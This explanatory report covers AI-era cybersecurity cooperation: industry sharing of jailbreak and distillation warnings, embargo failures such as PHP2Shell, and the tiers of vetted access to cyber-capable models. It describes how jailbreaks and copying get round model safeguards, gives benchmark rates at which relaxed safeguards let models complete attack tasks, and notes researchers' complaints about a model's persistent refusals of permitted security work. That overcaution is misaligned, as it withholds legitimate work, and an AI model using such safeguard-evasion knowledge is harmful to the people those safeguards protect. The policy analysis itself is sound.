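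A company that wants to copy a model might open thousands of accounts and send carefully chosen questions through them. If OpenAI notices the pattern and closes the accounts, the copier can turn to Anthropic or Google, unless OpenAI has told them what to look for.

OpenAI would benefit from giving that warning, because a copy of any leading American model would compete with its own products. In the example with six firms, suppose a warning about a copier costs 5 to send and is worth 6 to the firm that sends it and 3 to each of the others. The firm should send it even if nobody else ever contributes, so no expulsion rule is necessary.

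US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The companies also have a security reason to share what they know. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier then publishes the copied model, anyone can use it for attacks.

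The exchange therefore shows that fierce rivals can cooperate quickly when they all face a threat to their revenue. It is weaker evidence that one of them would promptly report an embarrassing flaw in its own model, which would mostly benefit competitors and the public. Legal doubts hold back even the sharing of information about common threats. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

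### What can outsiders check?

The Frontier Model Forum makes some of its work public. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers how developers decide that a model's cyber capabilities call for stronger safeguards. In November the Forum proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the scale takes account of the capability a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. The scale is modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale, which it worked on with its Glasswing partners.

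A common scale for scoring jailbreaks could make the private exchange work better. Members could agree, for example, to warn each other within a day of any jailbreak above a certain score. At present the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's progress report and May brief don't mention a minimum contribution or any penalty for failing to share. The Forum has not published the full agreement.

The lack of a quota may not matter much in a group this small. Six companies can easily see which of them has sent nothing for a year, whereas hardly anyone would notice in an ISAC with thousands of members. The threat of expulsion would be less convincing than in the Cyber Threat Alliance, because expelling Google would cut the others off from one of the few companies whose discoveries they most need. So the Forum probably depends on reputation and its members' goodwill, and only the members know whether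 these are enough.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch their own standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the organisation is modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine and expel its members. It is not yet clear whether the AI organisation would have such powers, or use them to make companies share information.

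Several important developers are outside the Forum. When Meserole testified in June, its members did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese company. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Chinese developers are unlikely to be early candidates, since the Forum helps its members detect Chinese copying. The absence of these developers limits what the Forum can achieve, because a criminal who cannot jailbreak one model can try another. Membership does not guarantee strong safeguards either. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found large differences in safeguards even between members' models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

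The Frontier Model Forum has a serious argument for keeping the exchange confidential. It wrote in its May brief that companies will share less if they fear that sharing will lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. It is particularly worried about rules under which a voluntary warning would trigger a duty to file an official incident report. Employees might then keep quiet about near misses, which are often the most useful to share because nobody has been hurt yet. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Some of the material is also dangerous in itself, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers as much as the developers trying to stop them.

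Critics reply that secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on the developers' word. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, tests unreleased models for many developers and has personal contacts at others. Yet in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that developers dispute how serious his organisation's findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. He and his co-authors want more disclosure to policymakers and the public. Their complaint concerns reports from outside researchers rather than the Forum's private channel, and FAR.AI has an interest in more outside scrutiny because it tests models. Still, if developers treat a well-connected tester this way, they may treat a competitor's warnings similarly.

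Research on ordinary threat information also casts some doubt on the need for secrecy. *Sharing Is Caring* analysed about a million real-world feeds from 2014 to 2022 on MISP, an open sharing platform. It argues that better-designed systems, or removing sensitive details before sharing, would address much of the concern about confidentiality. Removing details works less well for jailbreaks. A bank can delete its name from a report of a fake invoice and leave the warning intact, but the dangerous part of a jailbreak is the wording that makes it work.

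The Forum's argument is therefore strong for the contents of the exchange but much weaker for basic statistics about it. Without helping attackers, the Forum could publish the number of items in each category, the share that led a recipient to change something, and how long the changes took. It could also let an independent auditor examine the rest. The audits of the US government's feed did roughly this without publishing any indicators.

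## How are many parties told of a flaw in secret, and what goes wrong?

In coordinated disclosure, people who often work for competing companies keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Unlike the members of the Frontier Model Forum, they can't keep it secret forever, because users have to hear about a patch before they will install it. The procedure works fairly well with one finder and one maker, but when a flaw affects dozens of companies, someone often accidentally reveals something about it too early.

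### Deadlines for one finder and one maker

In the invented case of the file-unpacking library, the researcher took the simplest route and wrote to the two volunteers on day 3. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say, and to promise only what they can manage. The private reporting form on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, has no field for an embargo or a publication date, so the researcher and the maintainers have to agree on these themselves.

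After reproducing the fault, the volunteers write the patch in private, because a fix in the library's public code would reveal the flaw. They then release the patch with a short warning. Somebody, usually the finder, also publishes the full technical details, perhaps with the exploit, though not necessarily on the same day.

According to Anthropic, the industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Many finders instead count the 90 days from when they report the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, did much to make 90 days the norm.

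The 90 days give the maker time to repair the software without breaking something else, and they give the finder some leverage. A maker that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has little reason to hurry, since its customers don't know they are at risk. If the two volunteers had ignored the researcher, she could have published on day 93, and users could at least have stopped opening compressed files from strangers. Attackers would also have read her post, so finders prefer to only threaten publication.

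The 45 days give slow users time to install the patch. The volunteers released their patch on day 30, so the researcher would hold back her exploit until day 75. Until then, attackers have to work out the flaw from the patch themselves. The hospital installs the patch on day 75, just in time.

CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, also uses 45 days but counts them from the first report. It then publishes by default, whether or not a patch exists, though it makes exceptions.

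### Why more makers make it harder

Suppose a phone, two web browsers and the hospital's scan system all contain the library. If the phone's maker ships the fix on day 20, attackers can work out the flaw from it and use it against the other three products, whose users don't yet have a fix to install. The makers therefore agree on a common release time, which the slowest maker more or less decides.

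They also have to decide whom else to tell. The people who must write the patch come first, followed by those who package it for users. Large web hosts and firewall makers may come next, because they can protect customers who are slow to update. Telling each additional party protects more people but also makes a leak more likely. If every party has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 2% for two parties, 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Finders count as parties too, as the disclosure specialist Moussouris points out in *PHP2Shell* (2026), and a flaw can have several finders.

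A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the finder doesn't know which products contain the flaw or can't get their makers to answer. It finds contacts, passes on the report, proposes a publication date, mediates disagreements over it and publishes an advisory that covers all the products. Guidelines from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, recommend building contacts before a crisis, bringing in a coordinator where those contacts are missing, and being ready to respond quickly if the secret gets out early. The guidelines are voluntary, and about the worst a coordinator can do to a company that breaks an embargo is leave it out of the next one.

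### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to send people to fake websites even when they typed the right address. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as bank.com into the numbers that computers use. A server that needs a translation sends out a request and accepts the first reply with the right reference number, one of 65,536 possibilities. An attacker could send a forged reply with a guessed number, but if the real reply arrived first, the server stored it, often for hours, and the attacker had to wait to try again. Kaminsky noticed that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking about names that don't exist, such as 1.bank.com and 2.bank.com. Each name allowed a new guess, and one correct guess was enough to take over all of bank.com.

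Moussouris, then at Microsoft, helped him gather the companies that had to act. Sixteen people met on Microsoft's campus on 31 March, and on 8 July Microsoft, Cisco and many others released patches together. Moussouris calls it the first attempt at a disclosure on that scale.

The secret held for more than three months. The patch made servers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels on a computer's network connection. A forger now had to guess the port number too, which meant up to about four billion combinations of the two numbers. This is a sensible defence against any kind of guessing, so it didn't point to Kaminsky's trick.

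Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public before his talk on 6 August, which would have given users 29 days to install the patch. They got only 13, because on 21 July one researcher published a good guess and the security firm Matasano, which knew the details, accidentally posted an article confirming it. Exploit code was public two days later, and by the end of the month attackers had poisoned an AT&T server in Texas. The embargo still achieved its main purpose, because the patches were available before the details came out.

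### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about a flaw in the design of their processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them in advance. It throws away the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory, and a hostile program can infer secrets from them. An attack called Meltdown let a program read the operating system's memory, and another called Spectre made other programs expose theirs. On a cloud company's computers, one customer might have been able to read another's passwords.

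Chip companies, makers of operating systems and browsers, and cloud companies all had to work on the repairs. Google extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline, and the group agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, 222 days after Horn's report. Meanwhile, two other teams found Meltdown independently.

Linux developers work in public, which made the secret hard to keep. In December they rushed through a large change that slowed computers down, and onlookers wondered what could justify it. An AMD engineer gave them a strong clue when he wrote a message explaining why his company's chips didn't need the change. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious flaw in Intel chips on 2 January, and Google published the details the next day, six days earlier than planned.

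People argued for longer about who had been told in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told selected customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel replied that it had followed normal practice by telling companies that could help with the repair, and that it knew of no attacks. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were told in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, were not told at all. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. It first advised people to replace the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

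No large-scale attacks using either flaw became known, partly because there were simpler ways to steal data. The long embargo so did little visible damage, but it favoured large, well-connected companies. Smaller ones had to prepare fixes in days, while attackers read the same descriptions.

### PHP2Shell, 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in years, and a developer fixing one of the faults the audit found noticed another. If a request used up PHP's memory at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody found a way to exploit this, every possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team decided by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months, a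 delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

AI audits made the problem urgent. The security firm Calif began one on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that a stranger could use the fault to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz submitted another attack on 24 August. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the problem was.

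The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install. The fix therefore had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know, a job normally done by a coordinator. Cloudflare and other firewall companies prepared rules to protect sites that would be late to patch. Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working towards a release on 22 October.

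The trouble began on Friday 16 October, when one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his staff found the flaw that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. They received the full details on Saturday. Moussouris concludes that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

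On Tuesday 20 October, at around 15:00 UTC, the two flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. PHP announced that it would release the patches a day early. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit at work. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the Foundation could not release the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on Wednesday.

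Chainguard published its repaired version at 07:41 that Wednesday, more than six hours before everyone else. Lorenc said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release when that happens. Adermann replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that nobody had reported a working exploit. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if the first probe ended it.

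Lorenc's fear of attacks looks more reasonable in hindsight. Poireault reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Somebody had either obtained the details or found the flaws independently, and Chainguard's experience that Friday night suggests finding them was not very difficult. But the attempt doesn't show that anyone broke in, and publishing alone was a poor response even if attackers were active. It protected people who installed Chainguard's version, but it also let any attacker study the repair before the other distributors had released theirs. Asking the group to bring the common release forward would have been better, though the group might have refused.

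It is hard to tell how much harm those six hours did. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers, first recorded related activity at 08:36, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release, according to its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). However, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a suspicious request had reached another firm's decoys the previous evening, about 16 hours before the official patch. The CVE numbers and Calif's video were circulating by then, so Chainguard at most added to a rush that had already begun.

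By 28 October GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses. Two succeeded, both from the same address and against decoys that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. Decoys can't show how many real websites were compromised, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also found no initial wave of mass break-ins. He thinks the embargo largely held and that it was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. More careful attackers did better. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government.

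Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, which would leave a huge number of servers with permanent flaws, known as "forever days". An embargo protects those servers only by delaying when attackers learn about the flaws.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Chainguard's claim to have found the flaw before anyone gave it the details rests on Lorenc's word. It could have proved the claim by publishing a hash of a description of the flaw on the Friday night. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string or to write a second document with the same string.

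Anthropic uses this method for the flaws its models find in open-source software. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic 2026), the company writes up each finding in a fixed format, with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and assessments of its severity. It then publishes the document's hash, calculated with the standard function SHA-3-512, in a public ledger.

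At first, outsiders see only the hash and its date. Once Anthropic has sent a report to the maintainers, the ledger also shows the flaw's severity, the date of discovery and the report's status. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends, normally along with the original document. Anyone can then check that the document's hash matches the one in the ledger.

A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly this document when it published the hash, and has not since made the finding sound more impressive or moved it to a different project. The date is only as reliable as the record of it, so it helps if an outsider saved a copy of the ledger at the time. The document also needs to be too long to guess. If Anthropic hashed only the words "memory flaw in PHP", someone could discover them by hashing thousands of likely phrases until one matched.

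A hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since the hash of a false alarm looks like any other. Nor does it prove that a model found the flaw without help, that Anthropic reported it promptly or that the ledger includes everything the company has found. A dishonest developer could commit to a thousand guesses and later reveal only the 50 that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash, so the other 950 would stay visible as unrevealed or withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders never learn what it was. Counting hashes can also mislead. In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

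The ledger also does nothing to keep a secret from leaking. It mainly helps outsiders check a developer's claims afterwards.

### Do fixed deadlines still work?

A 90-day embargo makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw within 90 days. If the chance that one does is 0.2% a day, the chance over 90 days is about 16%. If AI models raise the daily chance to 2%, it becomes 84% over 90 days but only 25% over two weeks. Nobody knows the true rates, and they must vary a great deal between flaws, but the PHP problem favours shorter embargoes, because three finders reported it within two weeks and a fourth needed one night.

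Maintainers have the opposite problem. Suppose the two volunteers can deal with two reports a week and an AI developer sends them ten. The backlog grows by eight reports, or four weeks' work, every week. If they take reports in order, any that arrives after about the third week will miss a 90-day deadline, and publishing it on time would give attackers an unpatched flaw. Some maintainers describe something similar, and Anthropic says several have asked it to slow down, although a serious flaw found by Mythos takes only two weeks to patch on average. PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 21 October and also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

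Anthropic has kept the 90-day and 45-day periods, but it considers the severity of a finding and the maintainers' workload when deciding whom to contact. This reduces the burden on volunteer maintainers, but findings now wait at Anthropic before the people who could fix them hear of them. An attacker who finds one of those flaws in the meantime has a zero-day that Anthropic could have warned the maintainers about. Slowing down is therefore only safe if Anthropic reports the most severe findings first.

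Lorenc favours keeping embargoes until there is evidence of attacks and then releasing early. That is reasonable if the group agrees in advance on what counts as evidence. Otherwise, each member will apply its own standard, as Chainguard did.

The 45 days after a patch have probably lost more of their value than the 90 days before it. Volker Dusch, who works on AI and security for the PHP Foundation, told Barnes that anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster. A finder who withholds the details for 45 days still slows less capable attackers, with little downside, but the hospital can no longer count on having until day 75. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install patches faster, and to rely on protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

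Deadlines remain useful with makers who would otherwise do nothing. The PHP team knew of its memory problem in 2024, when no outside finder was pressing for a date, and still hadn't fixed it two years later. It fixed the problem 71 days after Calif's report. The deadline wasn't the only reason, because Calif had also shown that the flaw was dangerous, and the Foundation had hired more security staff in the meantime. Several of them worked on the fix full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. Two volunteers with the same flaw would probably have needed far more than 90 days, and a shorter deadline wouldn't have given them more time to work on it.

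## Who is admitted to the AI programmes, and on what terms?

Calif audited PHP with restricted models from OpenAI, and the PHP Foundation had scanned the same code with Anthropic's Mythos. Each first needed permission from the model's developer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic picked organisations whose software it considered most important, while OpenAI invited people who work in security to apply and then checked who they were. The two programmes have since become much more alike.

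### How Anthropic picked Glasswing's members

The 40 or so organisations that joined Glasswing alongside the launch partners in April 2026 all built or maintained critical software. They could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, few of which had been in the first group. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on each new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect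 more than 100 million people. The new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

This is a sensible way to allocate scarce places. The hospital in the invented example would never qualify, but the company that makes its scan system might, and a repair to that system protects every hospital that installs it. But the estimates are Anthropic's own, and its announcement doesn't explain how it made them, so an organisation that missed out couldn't tell how close it had come to qualifying.

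Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits run out, members pay by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists current prices of $8 and $40. A scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes one million would have cost $375 in April and would cost $120 now. Either sum is negligible for a bank, but dozens of scans would be a noticeable expense for a volunteer.

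In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme that let vetted security teams use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. The merger created the current Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing's members are moving into its top tier and don't need new approval for the current models.

By then, Anthropic had already released a public version of the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5, in June. It passed risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Today's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can pay to use that model, but programme membership determines how much of its ability to attack software they can use.

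### Three tiers of access

All three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program include the same models and differ mainly in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. The permitted work includes penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team is a group that does this sort of work regularly. The table summarises Anthropic's terms as of early December 2026.

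| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
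| **Users** | No set limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Evidence** | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, description of the work | Also proof of experience, such as an accreditation or certified testers | Authority to test such systems, details of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| **Security controls** | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
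| **Data retention** | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access too will require a phishing-resistant login, which is one that a fake website can't capture and reuse. The data retention period for Mythos models is normally 30 days. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and attacks that knock a system offline.

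A penetration testing firm can be considered for the middle tier if it provides one of the listed proofs of experience, such as a recent CVE that credits it with finding a flaw. A CVE is probably weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be, now that someone can find a serious flaw in PHP by giving an AI model a basic prompt. A firm with none of the listed proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

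Anthropic may refuse applicants whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Few organisations should need Specialized Access, the top tier, and Anthropic advises most operators of critical infrastructure to apply for Defense Access. Yet a healthcare company that joined Glasswing in June moves to Specialized Access automatically, while a similar company applying today would probably get Defense Access. Anthropic knows its earlier members better, which may justify some of the difference, but it is odd that the joining date matters so much.

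### What the tiers block

Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked every task on the first prompt for a user outside the programme. They blocked 46 for a user with Defense Access and none for a user with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. The other 16 were presumably too hard for it.

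The important boundary for these tasks is therefore between the first two tiers. A thief would get little help with them from a stolen Defense login, but would get the model's full ability from a Red Team login. It is reasonable, then, for Anthropic to require background checks and company devices for Red Team Access and to cap the number of users.

The test is less informative about whether Defense Access is useful to defenders. Whether blocking 46 tasks is good depends on whether they resemble attacks or a hospital's efforts to understand an attack. Anthropic warns that members of every tier may still meet refusals when they do permitted work. A second test of only permitted tasks would measure how often that happens.

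### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues for identity checks by noting that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might come from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack. Individuals could face fewer obstacles by verifying their identity through an automated check. But even when the programme began in February, security researchers who wanted the more permissive models needed an invitation.

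The April expansion added tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code that programmers write. Defenders need this ability to study malware, which usually comes without source code, but it also helps anyone looking for flaws in commercial products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that individuals could verify themselves on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. At first, OpenAI gave the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

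Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants. Eight were banks or other financial companies, and five had also been launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Open applications had not yet made the list of prominent members very different from Glasswing's. Calif was among the first to receive part of a separate $10 million in credits for security work.

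OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and split access into two tiers in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier provides the company's general models without the separate filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red provides models specially trained to find vulnerabilities and write exploits.

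OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue offers the same model without the filters, but it completed only 2.0% because it was still trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

An older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, reached 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. Some of what OpenAI has since allowed is fairly alarming. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that approved defenders still couldn't get help with tasks such as stealing login details. In August, OpenAI's examples of how GPT-5.6-Cyber was more useful included a tool that bypasses the Mac's password protection and decrypts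 Chrome cookies. A penetration tester might well need such a tool, but a thief could use it to take over accounts, because cookies can keep a person logged in to a website.

According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants to Daybreak must identify themselves, describe their work and be willing to answer further questions, even after they get access. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from getting in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI also monitors use and requires legal attestations.

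Early that month, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because one company may have several workspaces. In November, *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a new model for OpenAI's programme. OpenAI trained the model to stay within the limits that a researcher sets.

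### Who has trouble getting in

Independent researchers have the clearest grievance against Anthropic's rules. An individual can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good their record, so even someone who writes exploits for a living and reports every flaw responsibly has to join or found a company to qualify. OpenAI offers both of its tiers to approved individuals. Anthropic has some reason for caution, because an employer can supply locked-down devices, check a person's background and notice odd behaviour, and nobody does this for a freelancer. But Anthropic could ask experienced individuals to use a secure computer it controls instead of excluding them all.

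The two volunteers who maintain the file-unpacking library could each apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. They would need a paid subscription and government photo ID, and might have to take a live selfie. A maintainer who works under a pseudonym would have to reveal their real name to Anthropic.

Free scanning avoids most of these obstacles. In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which uses the company's strongest models to regularly check open-source projects that sign up. OpenAI's free scanning had already reached more than 1,000 projects by April. Volunteers get the results without having to run a restricted model, but they still have to deal with the findings in their spare time. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software or try new ways of securing it, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity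 capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Small organisations struggle more with money and staff than with the formal rules. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The sum is ten times the value of Glasswing's original credits. Much of it is presumably computing valued at OpenAI's own prices, which would cost the company less than the same amount in cash.

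A hospital with one security employee may be better off hiring a firm that already has access to the model. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved security firm can run the model on a customer's systems and send the customer a finished report. The customer never gives the model instructions or sees its raw answers. The firm needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove a firm that uses its membership for customers without that approval. At the start of October, Anthropic accepted such applications only for services, but it now also considers defensive products whose users can't direct the model.

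OpenAI has gone further with this approach. By September, its partners were offering more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak's models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* argues that most organisations want these abilities in tools they already use. A good security firm offers much the same advantages as an ISAC that runs a model for its members. But it also collects a list of many customers' unpatched flaws, which makes it a more attractive target.

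Cloud companies can be another obstacle. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, doesn't yet support. Most Bedrock customers therefore can't join through that service, even if they otherwise qualify.

Organisations outside the United States face more uncertainty, because even if they meet every security requirement, their access may depend on relations between their own government and the US government. Glasswing has had foreign members since June, but a French power company that wants Specialized Access must now pass a review involving the US government. Later in June, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, and it first announced a restoration only for "a set of US organizations". OpenAI also started its $1 billion scheme in the United States and said it intended to expand to partner countries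 within weeks.

### Should the developer choose?

A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to base access on clear criteria and identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time, so that small defenders could get in as well as large ones.

The practical half of this argument is convincing. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations in two months. At that rate, admitting 200,000 would take more than 160 years.

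The claim about fairness is harder to assess. An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real security researcher, but a researcher can still sell an exploit. The developer therefore has to use some judgement, unless it is willing to give its most permissive model to everyone who passes the check. Fixed criteria also favour large companies, which already have annual reports, certificates and managed laptops. A good two-person firm may have none of these.

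Anthropic argued for starting with a small group mainly because time was short. It didn't yet have adequate safeguards for a general release, and it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A few dozen well-chosen organisations could start repairing the most widely used software immediately, and others could copy their methods later. A small group also has fewer logins to steal.

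This is a good argument for being selective for a short period, but it gives little reason to keep the group small once other models catch up. OpenAI nearly caught up within weeks, but attackers didn't necessarily have an equally capable model, because OpenAI also restricted its most permissive one.

OpenAI's behaviour at that point also weakens its argument. When it had a permissive model about as strong as Mythos, it offered a limited preview to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, as Anthropic might have done. In August it delayed the release of another model, Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes an OpenAI plan that rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a small number of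 selected organisations, a description that Anthropic's present programme would fit.

Anthropic has moved at least as far, and now takes applications, lists the evidence it wants and admits individuals to its lowest tier. Both companies have an accessible tier that blocks most attack-like requests and a more exclusive one that allows nearly all of them. But OpenAI counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users, while Anthropic is wary of companies that mainly serve such organisations.

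Both companies also have a commercial reason to favour this compromise. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them sell their most powerful models while keeping the hacking abilities away from most people. It also gives them influence over which security firms can offer the best products, which is partly a matter for antitrust law. Published criteria limit that influence somewhat, because a rejected firm can compare its evidence with them.

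### Losing access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access, and some suspensions are automatic. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, everyone there loses access until it is back within the limit.

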